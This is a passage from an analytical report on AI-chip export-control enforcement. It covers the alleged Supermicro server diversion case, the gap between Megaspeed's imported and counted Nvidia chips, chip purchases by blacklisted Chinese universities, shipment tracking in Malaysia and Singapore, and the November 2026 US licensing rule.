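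Comparing serial numbers with an invoice shows only whether the labels match the paperwork. In this case, the people under inspection allegedly controlled both, so a match was no evidence that the servers were there. Counting boxes would not have confirmed their presence either.

Switching a server on is a much better test, because a replica cannot run a program. If every server in a warehouse is a replica, testing one is enough. If one in ten is a replica, an inspector who tests 20 at random has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). The inspector has to choose which servers to test, though, and the warehouse needs enough power to run them.

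Billions of dollars of servers still in boxes months after delivery should have raised doubts even if each label was correct. AI servers lose value quickly as new models come out, so a company that buys them for its own data centre has a strong reason to install them promptly.

### How investigators built the case

The servers' route helped investigators. Many of the servers started in the United States, so the exporter had to declare the shipments to US authorities, and much of the correspondence about them passed through an American company. US courts can order companies and banks within their reach to hand over such records.

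Shipping records can show that servers went to Taiwan and then to Company-1, but they are less useful once someone repackages the goods and falsifies the documents. Payment records still help identify the real customer, for example by showing that a Chinese businessman financed an order that a Southeast Asian or Japanese company placed in its own name.

Messages matter most for proving what the defendants knew. The Department of Justice says the defendants used encrypted applications to discuss how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to hide this from Supermicro's compliance team. Encryption protects a message while it travels, but the phones at each end usually keep a readable copy. In an April 2025 text quoted by prosecutors, Liaw thanked Shao for "bringing big business". This would be innocent on its own, but the alleged text naming Megaspeed as the real buyer behind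 the Japanese order makes it damaging.

Investigators also had surveillance footage from the warehouse showing two men preparing the replicas before the Commerce inspection. Prosecutors identify one of them as Sun.

The cases took a long time compared with the life of an AI chip. The scheme began around October 2023, according to AsiaOne, so the first charges came about 29 months later. They came ten months after the $510 million of shipments and three months after the December inspection. Shao was indicted nine months after the first charges. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the investigation behind that indictment had run for more than a year, so it had begun by early December 2025.

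### What a seller has to know

How much knowledge the government must prove depends on the penalty it seeks. Suppose a server maker sells 500 servers to a Japanese company, a sale that needs no licence, and the buyer sends them to China.

A seller who properly checked the buyer's documents but was deceived by them has probably committed no crime. BIS can impose civil penalties for many violations without proving knowledge, but a seller whose own export was lawful is not automatically liable for what a dishonest buyer does afterwards.

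Suppose instead that the salesman visited the buyer's site, saw that it lacked the power to run 500 servers and asked nothing further. Under the EAR, officials can infer knowledge from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. The seller may have broken the rules even though nobody told the salesman where the servers were going.

To convict someone under the Export Control Reform Act, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person acted wilfully. Courts generally take this to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. If a salesman discussed delivery addresses in China and helped to hide them from the compliance department, that would be strong evidence of wilfulness. Prosecutors say Liaw did roughly that, and Liaw denies the charges.

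A company can also be criminally liable for a crime an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if it violates company policy. Cadence, a US maker of chip-design software, agreed in 2025 to plead guilty over sales to a Chinese military university and to pay about $140 million. Prosecutors have therefore chosen not to charge Supermicro so far. If charged, the company could cite their own account to a jury, in which the defendants deceived its compliance team, but this would not be a complete defence because Liaw sat on its board.

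The main penalties are these:

| Type | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Prison, conspiracy to violate export controls | 20 years |
| Prison, conspiracy to smuggle or to defraud the United States | 5 years for each count |
| Criminal fine under the Export Control Reform Act | $1 million per violation |
| Civil penalty | About $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
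| Loss of export privileges after a conviction | 10 years |

For a large seller, the civil penalty can be far greater than the statutory criminal fine, because it can reach twice the value of the shipments. On the $510 million of shipments, that would be just over $1 billion. Under a separate federal law, a court can also set a criminal fine at twice the gain from the offence. In practice, BIS settles for much less than the maximum. Seagate, which makes hard drives, agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million over about $1.1 billion of sales to Huawei, where the maximum was about $2.2 billion.

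### Suspects outside the United States

US export law applies to foreigners who handle goods under the EAR, wherever they are, so prosecutors can charge a Taiwanese manager or a Chinese financier as readily as a Californian. Getting the foreigners into court is harder. In March FBI agents arrested Liaw and Sun, and the Department of Justice presented both in court in northern California. Chang remained out of US authorities' reach, and Shao is now out of reach too.

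The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan or China, and Chinese law forbids the extradition of Chinese citizens. Treaties with countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand generally require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. Breaking a US licence rule may not be a crime in those countries, though lying to a seller could count as fraud. Where extradition isn't possible, prosecutors have to wait for a suspect to travel to a country that will arrest them.

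Local prosecutors have an easier task because Taiwan can try its own residents under its own law without extradition. In August 2026 Taiwan charged nine people, including one Nvidia employee and two from Supermicro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). The United States can share evidence, but it cannot decide whom Taiwan charges or how severely Taiwanese courts punish them.

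### Other federal cases

The Supermicro case is many times larger than the others. The table includes the Thai route described in MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026) and the Earthmade charge that Constantin reported. Intervals start with the first alleged exports, except for Supermicro, where the interval starts with the alleged beginning of the scheme.

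| Case | Alleged goods | Route to China | Charge or plea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion of servers bought | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | First charges in March 2026, after 29 months |
| Earthmade Computer | $300 million of servers | From a seller in California | Charge around the start of October 2026 |
| Hao Global | At least $160 million of chips, including attempted exports | From a company in Texas | Guilty pleas in October 2025, after 12 months |
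| ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars of chips | Singapore and Malaysia | Charges in August 2025, after 34 months |
| Florida case (Ho and others) | 400 A100s, plus later orders | Malaysia and Thailand | Charges in November 2025, after 13 months |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Millions of dollars of chips sought | Thailand | Charges in March 2026 |

Each of these cases centres on a person or company in the United States. This probably reflects where American investigators can work more than where smuggling happens. A network that bought Taiwanese-built servers through an Asian reseller and paid outside the American banking system would leave them far less evidence.

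### What prosecution achieves

Charges can break up a working network. Supermicro dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two men, so the alleged scheme lost its people inside the company. The buyers and financiers in Asia lost a supplier, but those who were never arrested can look for another.

The deterrent should be strongest for American firms and their staff, who have the most to lose, but Supermicro's history gives some reason to doubt this. Fortune (2026) notes that the company had broken export rules before. It pleaded guilty in 2006 over computer parts that went to Iran and paid a $150,000 fine, which is tiny compared with the sales at stake two decades later. Most of the conduct now alleged came before the first large AI-chip prosecutions, so it cannot show whether those prosecutions deter anyone. The alleged deception of a Commerce officer in December 2025 counts more against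 deterrence, because the Florida and ALX charges were public by then.

Prosecutions also produce much of the evidence used to estimate smuggling. Without subpoenas and seized phones, outsiders would probably not have learned that $510 million worth of servers went to China in three weeks.

Prosecutions rarely bring the chips back, because a US court can order the forfeiture of servers in a Texas warehouse but has no power over a data centre in China. Authorities did better when they intervened before the goods left. They seized more than $50 million of Nvidia products and cash in the Hao Global investigation. In the Florida case, the 400 A100s had already gone, but authorities stopped two later shipments of H100 and H200 chips.

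## Megaspeed: when imported chips and counted chips do not match

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Nvidia says it later found nearly all of the other 50,000, but it has not published a count. As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor Singapore had announced charges against Megaspeed itself.

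A complete count of the chips could show whether any had gone missing, but not whether Chinese companies were using the ones that remained. Such use was usually lawful until November 2026.

### How a little-known company bought so many chips

Megaspeed was incorporated in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to business filings cited in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). Many reports say it was founded in 2023. Nvidia made it an official cloud partner in November 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

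Megaspeed buys servers, installs them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia, and rents them to companies that train or run AI models. One of its main customers is Alibaba, the Chinese internet company. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing power in Southeast Asia, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. The total is close to the value of Megaspeed's imports, so Alibaba may have financed much of the hardware. However, nobody has published how much of the money went to Megaspeed. The same person said such prepayments are common in the industry.

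Reporters have since found larger sums, but the figures count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $4.6 billion, 136,000 chips | Imports in Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, 2023 to November 2025 |
| About 86,000 chips | What Nvidia first found at Megaspeed's sites |
| $787 million | Imports after Nvidia said it had cut Megaspeed off |
| $7.5 billion, 240,000 chips | Shipments that The Information linked to a network around Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive |
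| $13.3 billion | Megaspeed's known deals as of November 2026 |

Only the first figure can be compared directly with Nvidia's count. A total for deals may include undelivered orders or count the same servers twice if they were resold. The 240,000 chips may include some that Megaspeed never imported. The import total has barely changed. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* put it at $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion in December 2026.

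The $787 million figure comes from a Bloomberg investigation described in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the average price of the earlier imports, about $34,000 a chip, it would buy roughly 23,000 chips, or fewer if they were newer models. Some of that amount may already be counted in the $4.6 billion. Megaspeed could have imported these chips even if Nvidia stopped its own sales, because server makers and resellers may have been selling machines they already had.

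### Where the other 50,000 chips might have been

Counting errors could explain part of the gap. Customs entries may list servers, boards or single processors, so the chip count depends on how they are converted. But if Megaspeed had imported only 86,000 chips, they would have cost about $53,000 each, which looks high for a mix that included older models. Double counting is harder to rule out. A server that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia could appear in both countries' import records. That would inflate both the value and the number of chips, leaving the average price unchanged. To explain the whole gap, more than a third of the recorded chips would have to be duplicates.

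Some chips were in storage. US inspectors who visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre in late 2024 found Nvidia servers still sealed in their crates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China get $2 billion*. Nvidia later said it found more chips by visiting more warehouses, which also supports storage as an explanation. A company can receive servers before its data centre has enough power to run them. But an inspector would also expect to see sealed crates if the owner planned to ship the servers elsewhere, so the evidence fits both storage and diversion.

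A count would also miss chips in transit between sites, but probably not 50,000 of them, which is about a year's imports at Megaspeed's average rate since March 2023.

Megaspeed could also have sold servers to other companies in Southeast Asia. Such sales usually needed no US licence if the buyer had no Chinese parent, but no published records show sales on that scale. Servers can also leave a site when a data centre removes a tenant. A data-centre company owned by the investment firm Bain Capital removed Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. A count at the same address after the servers left would find fewer chips even if none had gone to China.

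The evidence for diversion became stronger in November 2026. Bloomberg reported in *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) that two Chinese firms had installed chips from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200, in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Nvidia has never had permission to sell those chips in China. TechSpot then reported in *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said a server found in Shanghai with restricted chips had originally gone to Malaysia.

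The Shanghai findings make it likely that people connected with Megaspeed helped some chips reach China, but they do not show that those chips came from the missing 50,000. The December indictment in the Supermicro case, which alleges that servers were diverted on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, does not show this either. If other companies ordered and imported those servers, the chips in them were never among the 136,000.

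### What a supplier's count can prove

Nvidia is in some ways well placed to count its own chips, because it knows which serial numbers it has made and can often trace them to a server maker. But it has no legal power to enter a customer's warehouse, so it can inspect only what the customer agrees to show. It also has a commercial interest in the result of the count when the customer is one of its largest.

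A convincing count would match each serial number to a sales record, include every warehouse and test whether the machines run. Checking serial numbers would also show whether any servers had been counted twice because they were moved from one site to another between visits. Nvidia has not published how it did its own count or the dates of its visits.

Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could settle how many chips Megaspeed has, but the law firm works for Megaspeed, which can probably decide how much of the result to publish. The census also comes more than a year after Nvidia stopped selling to the company, so even if the lawyers find 136,000 chips, they will still have to establish that the chips were in the same places in 2025.

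### Moving chips to China and renting them to Chinese customers

Sending an H100 or a more powerful chip from Malaysia to China has needed a US licence since October 2022, before Megaspeed took its present name. Keeping the same chip in Malaysia and renting it to a Chinese company generally did not need one, because BIS did not count renting as an export. News reports often treat the two as one practice, because both let Chinese companies use restricted chips.

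There were exceptions before the November 2026 rule restricted renting more broadly. In May 2025 BIS warned that a seller might need a licence if it knew that a cloud company would use the chips to train AI models for Chinese work on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The January 2026 policy also includes safeguards against remote use, but they cover only the chips exported under it.

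This table gives the position before that rule for an H100 in Malaysia:

| What happens | Licence needed? | Would a count reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed sends the chip to Shanghai | Yes | Yes, if the count covers every site |
| Megaspeed keeps it and rents it to Alibaba for ordinary AI work | No | No |
| A seller supplies it to a cloud company whose parent has its headquarters in China | Yes, since November 2023 | No |
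| A seller supplies it knowing that the cloud company will train models for Chinese military intelligence | Possibly | No |

Investigators can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is rented to a customer in Beijing or Jakarta. To find out who uses it, they need contracts, payment records or network data. Those records can also show that a suspicious-looking company has a real business. Alibaba's prepayment, for example, makes it more plausible that Megaspeed bought so many chips to rent them out.

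Renting can provide nearly as much computing power as a large smuggling operation. The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was deploying 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). That is about 90,000 H100e, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 111,000 for all of Megaspeed's missing chips. The arrangement could be lawful if a company without a Chinese parent owned the B200s.

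### Why Megaspeed's ownership matters

If Megaspeed's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, the sellers would have needed licences, so most of the sales could have been unlawful even if all 136,000 chips were where they were supposed to be.

Nvidia has said that Megaspeed is fully owned and operated outside China and has no Chinese shareholders, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. Singapore filings are consistent with that description. Alice Huang controlled the company until late 2023, then transferred her ownership to Swiftdata, another Singapore-registered company. The New York Times, however, traced the ownership to shell companies run from Shanghai. Both accounts could be accurate, because a share register lists the legal owner but may not show who funds or directs the company.

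The company's old name adds to the doubts. In a letter reproduced in swark.today's *Senator Cotton Requests Investigation into Megaspeed for Skirting U.S. Export Laws* (2025), Senator Tom Cotton called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, which he described as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. A past connection would not decide the legal question, because sellers had to consider where Megaspeed's parent company was located at the time of each sale.

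According to Stanciuc, Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that Alice Huang was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she had claimed. That is hard to reconcile with the filings, which show that she had controlled the company and was its chief executive and chair.

Hidden ownership also makes diversion harder to detect. An independent owner who lost 50,000 chips, worth about $1.7 billion at the average import price, would report it to the police and insurers, but an owner who had arranged the shipments would not. That owner could also give inspectors whatever records they asked for.

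Loans create a similar problem. Speedmatrix, one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries, pledged its entire business to Apex as collateral. Speedmatrix had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit, or about $2.2 billion, at the end of 2024. The pledge alone didn't make Apex the owner. But Apex has a Chinese parent, so if Speedmatrix defaulted and Apex took the servers, the transfer would need a licence even if the servers stayed where they were.

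### The US and Singaporean inquiries

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Commerce agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in Singapore and interviewed Alice Huang, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took over the criminal side of the investigation.

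The US government described these steps in a joint statement on 17 November 2026, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Six days later, BIS added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four related companies to the Entity List, with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, which is a much lower standard than a prosecutor has to meet. BIS did not find that any diversion had occurred.

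The listing came 17 months after the inspection. It can block new purchases and spare parts but does not recover the chips Megaspeed already has. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the decision. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. House Democrats have requested records about the case.

Since February 2025, Singapore has been investigating possible false declarations about server purchases, not breaches of US licensing rules. Police are still looking into Megaspeed and six people linked to it. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said police released Alice Huang after finding no basis for prosecution, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Singapore says it has received only "limited" help from the United States despite repeated requests. Cooperation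 matters because US investigators have Nvidia's sales records, while evidence about what Megaspeed told its suppliers may be in Singapore.

### Nvidia chips at blacklisted Chinese universities

Customs records show chips arriving in Southeast Asia. Chinese procurement records provide evidence of purchases inside China, because public universities have to publish many of them. According to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026), CNN found that at least six universities on the US blacklist had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, two of them in the last few months.

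*PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) covers Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. The university bought two H200s from a local supplier in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan ($123,000). In January its cybersecurity school had awarded two seven-month contracts for access to servers with eight H200s each. Each contract cost about half as much as the two chips.

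What such a record proves depends on the chip model. The university also rented A100s and A800s, which Nvidia once sold lawfully in China, so a supplier could be using old stock. Nvidia said in 2024 that chips in an earlier set of tenders had been exported before the restrictions, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Chinese institutions acquired Nvidia AI chips despite US export ban*. That explanation does not work for the H200, which Nvidia has never been free to sell to China without a licence.

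Licensed H200s did not reach Chinese internet companies until August 2026. The servers the university rented in January therefore probably held smuggled chips or were outside China, but the records do not include the servers' location. The two chips it bought in October could have arrived under another company's licence. Even then, passing them to the university would have required a separate licence, which BIS would normally refuse.

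A tender shows what a buyer wants. An award, which shows who agreed to supply it, is better evidence because Chinese law requires the buyer to check that the supplier can deliver before signing, but neither proves that the chips arrived. *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*, published by The Wire China, found that at least 23 of Nvidia's Chinese partners had won bids since 2022 to supply Entity List organisations with military ties, but the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

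Some buyers don't name the chip they want. Live in the Future reports that the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found tenders from at least seven institutions, several of which asked for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200 has exactly that amount, and no Chinese chip matched it. This is good evidence of what the buyers wanted, though a supplier might have delivered something else. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that other purchases are hidden in large orders for many products. A search for Nvidia's product names would miss many of these purchases.

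The records are a poor guide to the size of the trade because private companies, which probably buy most of the smuggled chips, do not have to publish their purchases. Nvidia points out that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, far more than these documents show, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. This weakens any claim that the universities are training leading AI models with the chips. But much military research needs far less computing power. One April contract called for only 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow.

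## Following each shipment through Malaysia and Singapore

In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that the United States had asked his country to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips. US officials wanted the servers to reach the data centres named in the paperwork and stay there.

Companies already keep most of the records needed to follow each shipment, but no government can see them all because they belong to half a dozen firms in several countries. In November 2026 the United States turned to a blunter method and began requiring a licence before most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries can receive an advanced AI chip.

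### Who holds the record at each handover

An H100 on its way to a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, passes through several companies. Nvidia gives the chip a serial number and sells it, usually on a board with seven others, to a server maker. The server maker fits the board into a chassis, which has its own serial number. A distributor buys the servers in bulk and sells some to a reseller, which finds the data centre as a customer.

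| Handover | Who has the best record | What it should show | Can BIS see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia to server maker | Nvidia | Serial numbers of the chips | Yes |
| Server maker to distributor | Server maker | Which chips are in which server, and the delivery address | Yes if the maker is American, less easily if it is Taiwanese |
| Distributor to reseller | Distributor | Invoice, perhaps with the servers' serial numbers | Usually only with local help |
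| Reseller to data centre | Reseller | Invoice and delivery note | Usually only with local help |
| Data centre to a later buyer | Data centre | List of its equipment, and what it sold | Usually only with local help |

The EAR require everyone in this chain to keep records of a controlled transaction for five years and to produce them when BIS asks. In the United States, BIS can back up a request with a subpoena. BIS can add a reseller in Kuala Lumpur to the Entity List for ignoring a request, but it cannot search the reseller's office.

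Customs services see goods only when they cross a border, so a sale between two companies in Malaysia produces no customs record. A customs declaration normally gives the type, value and weight of the goods, but not the serial number of each chip.

A server and its invoice may also go to different countries. In its accounts for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed about 18 percent of its revenue to Singapore because it sent the bills there, but it shipped less than 2 percent of its goods there by value. Large companies often run their purchasing from a Singapore office and put the machines elsewhere. A Malaysian official trying to find out who paid for a server in Johor may therefore need documents from Singapore.

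### What happens to the serial number

An inspector can read the label on a chassis in seconds, but a technician can swap the board that holds its eight GPUs without touching that label. Each GPU has an identifier that software can read, but only while the server is running.

Honest companies also lose track of chips. If 3 percent of the chips in a 10,000-chip data centre fail in a year, technicians will replace 300 of them with chips that have different serial numbers, and somebody has to record every swap. Resellers split up consignments, build servers from parts of other servers, and sell used machines without a list of what is inside.

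Smugglers can change the labels. In the Hao Global investigation, US prosecutors alleged that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company called Sandkyan.

A shared register, in which every company reported the serial numbers of the chips it received and passed on, would help with some of this. Fist and Grunewald proposed a similar system for AI chips in 2023. A register could not prevent a sale to China, but if a chip turned up in Shanghai, investigators could look up the last company that reported having it and question that company first.

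### Why the difficulty grows with the trade

Suppose companies record each handover correctly 98 percent of the time. After five handovers, about 90 percent of the chips have a complete record (0.98⁵). In a shipment of 10,000, that leaves about 960 chips with a gap in their history, although nobody has stolen or smuggled anything. If smugglers then take 200 chips, investigators have to look for those chips among the clerical errors.

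More resellers mean more possible routes. Five resellers that all trade with one another form 10 pairs, and fifty form 1,225. Registering a company in Singapore costs a few hundred dollars, so smugglers can also add a reseller whenever they need one. Checking who is behind the company can take an investigator weeks.

Tracing a shipment is slow when its records are spread across several countries. Malaysian officials can demand invoices from a Malaysian reseller, but they have to ask Singapore for the distributor's and Taiwan for the server maker's. One slow reply can leave the trail incomplete for months, and the server may have changed hands again by then.

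### Why lithography machines are easier to track

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on wafers. Caines and colleagues, the Federal Reserve economists, judged these machines easier to track than chips because manufacturers sell so few of them.

ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for lithography machines, sold 418 of them in 2024. Only 44 were of its most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light and costs about €190 million on average. By comparison, Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips.

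The machines are also hard to hide. An advanced one weighs more than 150 tonnes and travels in dozens of containers. ASML's engineers spend months installing it and return to maintain it, so ASML knows where it is and whether it works. For the same money, a buyer could get roughly 750 eight-chip servers. Each fits in a van, and many engineers outside Nvidia know how to install them.

Tracking whole lithography machines does not show where their parts go. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine partly with second-hand components from older ASML equipment. The parts of a dismantled machine are small and have many sellers, so they are about as hard to track as a shipment of chips.

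### Singapore's fraud case

In February 2025, before the American request to Malaysia became public, Singapore's police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud, two Singaporeans and a Chinese citizen named Li Ming, whose case is on Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling.

Prosecutors allege that the men lied to suppliers about who would end up with the servers. That is an offence under Singapore's penal code whatever the goods are, so the charges do not depend on US export law. K Shanmugam, then home affairs minister, said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. The transactions came to about $390 million. Shanmugam did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination.

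That uncertainty matters less for fraud than it would for an export offence, because Singapore has to prove the lie, and most of the evidence for that is in Singapore. Even so, the court postponed the case several times in 2025 while police waited for information from abroad.

Singapore Customs has also advised companies that deal in advanced chips to take account of other countries' export controls and to be open about where their goods are going. The advisory creates no new offence, so it mainly affects companies that want to stay on good terms with the authorities and their suppliers.

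### Malaysia's permit rule

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit to export, tranship or send in transit high-performance AI chips of US origin. The trade ministry relied on a clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010 that covers goods not on Malaysia's list of controlled items. The clause requires companies to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if they know or have reason to suspect that the goods will be misused.

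This gave Malaysian officials grounds under their own law to stop a container. Before that, an exporter who described a server correctly could ship it to Hong Kong without breaking any Malaysian rule.

The permit falls well short of monitoring every shipment because it applies only when chips leave Malaysia or pass through it. It creates no record of who receives chips on arrival or buys them inside the country, and it doesn't affect a data centre that keeps its chips and rents them out. The permit covers chips of "US origin", but customs officers would normally say that a chip made in Taiwan comes from Taiwan, so the rule works only if they look at who designed it.

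Little public evidence shows what the permit rule has achieved. The best test would be whether the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records has narrowed, but that estimate combines 2024 and 2025, so it includes 18 months before the rule and fewer than six after it.

### Why neither country enforces US law as such

The United States applies the EAR to a controlled chip wherever it goes, but Malaysian and Singaporean police enforce their own countries' laws. Both countries have export control laws with lists that largely follow agreements among groups of supplier countries, and both carry out United Nations Security Council sanctions. The US limits on AI chips come from neither source. Singapore's government says it has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls but will not tolerate companies using their links to Singapore to evade them.

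Malaysia has promised more in writing. In a trade agreement signed in October 2025, it agreed to align with US export controls and to keep its companies from undermining them. The agreement was to take effect only after both countries had completed their domestic procedures. Even then, it would be a promise from one government to another, so Malaysia would still need its own legislation to prosecute violators.

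Both governments have good commercial reasons to be careful about how strictly they check shipments. Malaysia does about 13 percent of the world's chip assembly, testing and packaging, and its state of Johor has attracted billions of dollars of data-centre investment from American and Chinese companies. Singapore's trade is about three times the size of its economy, and companies use its port partly because goods pass through quickly. Opening every server would delay thousands of lawful shipments to catch a few unlawful ones, and Singapore and Malaysia would be paying for inspections mostly to protect an American policy.

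Malaysia and Singapore also have reasons to cooperate. Their data centres need Nvidia's chips, and a country known for smuggling could lose its supply. Washington can also offer better terms, such as the looser export controls BIS announced for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that, under the November rule, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter export rules. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported that Singapore was reviewing the rule.

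### The guidance on Chinese-owned companies

In the first US measure of 2026, BIS issued guidance on 31 May confirming that suppliers still need a license to sell to Chinese-owned buyers outside China. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into the section of the EAR that set up worldwide licensing. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, some sellers were unsure whether the older one still applied. BIS confirmed that it did, for every destination outside the United States.

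The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) says that the Commerce Department created an opening with its 2025 announcement. Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). The officials have the better legal argument, because BIS had waived only what was new. But the law firm commentary *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) describes the guidance as a response to confusion in the industry, and BIS took a year to clear it up. (Tech Times calls it an 18-month gap, but only about 12 months passed between the announcement and the guidance.)

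Until further notice, the guidance let genuine data-centre operators that otherwise followed the EAR keep using, storing and servicing chips already in place. A Chinese-owned data centre that had bought H100s during the year when the licence requirement was unclear could therefore keep running them. The seller was in a weaker position, because BIS now said the sale had needed a licence all along.

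### The November rule: licences for five countries

On 16 November 2026 BIS announced an interim final rule (RIN 0694-AK50), which took effect three days later. "Interim final" means the rule applies before the public has commented. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order.

The rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The requirement also covers transfers within each country, so a Malaysian reseller now needs a licence to sell a server to another company in Malaysia.

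The five-country requirement does not apply to companies headquartered in the United States or to their subsidiaries. An American cloud company can still receive chips for its data centre in Johor without a licence, as long as the supplier reports the transaction. BIS has published instructions for these reports and warns that they may change.

BIS also tightened the rules at the start of the supply chain. Its January 2025 due-diligence rule already required foundries and packaging firms to presume that certain advanced chips needed a licence. The new rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence, which now includes Singapore. In January 2025 TSMC reportedly stopped supplying PowerAIR, a Singapore design company, over concerns that its chips were reaching Huawei.

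### The November rule: data centres and remote access

A separate part of the rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will review these applications case by case.

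Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of more than 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them, or about 95 servers, exceed the threshold. Roughly 300 B200s would reach it. The 36,000 B200s that ByteDance was reportedly deploying in Malaysia would have almost 120 times the threshold TPP.

The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share work and data over a network. A Chinese developer could perhaps stay below it by renting 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres. That would suit a company that wants to run a finished model, because each site can serve its own users. To train one large model on all 7,000 chips, the developer would have to connect the sites, and the threshold would then apply to their combined total.

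The control also applies if a data centre later changes its customers. Suppose a Thai operator buys 2,000 H100s under licence for local banks, then rents them to a Chinese AI company. The operator now needs a licence for the new use, even though the chips have not moved.

BIS left out commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. This exclusion will be hard to enforce because the same GPUs can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day, and the operator may have to rely solely on what the customer says they are being used for.

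These invented cases show how the two requirements fit together:

| Transaction after 19 November 2026 | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s to a Malaysian university | Yes | Country |
| 8 H100s to an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia, for its own use | No, if the supplier reports it | US headquarters |
| 8 H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan | Yes | Buyer's parent |
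| 2,000 H100s to a Japanese data centre that will rent them all to a Chinese AI developer | Yes | Remote access above the threshold |
| 500 H100s to the same data centre, with no other Chinese customers | No | Below the threshold |
| 2,000 H100s to the same data centre, only to recommend products for a Chinese online shop | No | Recommender system |

### Who has 90 days

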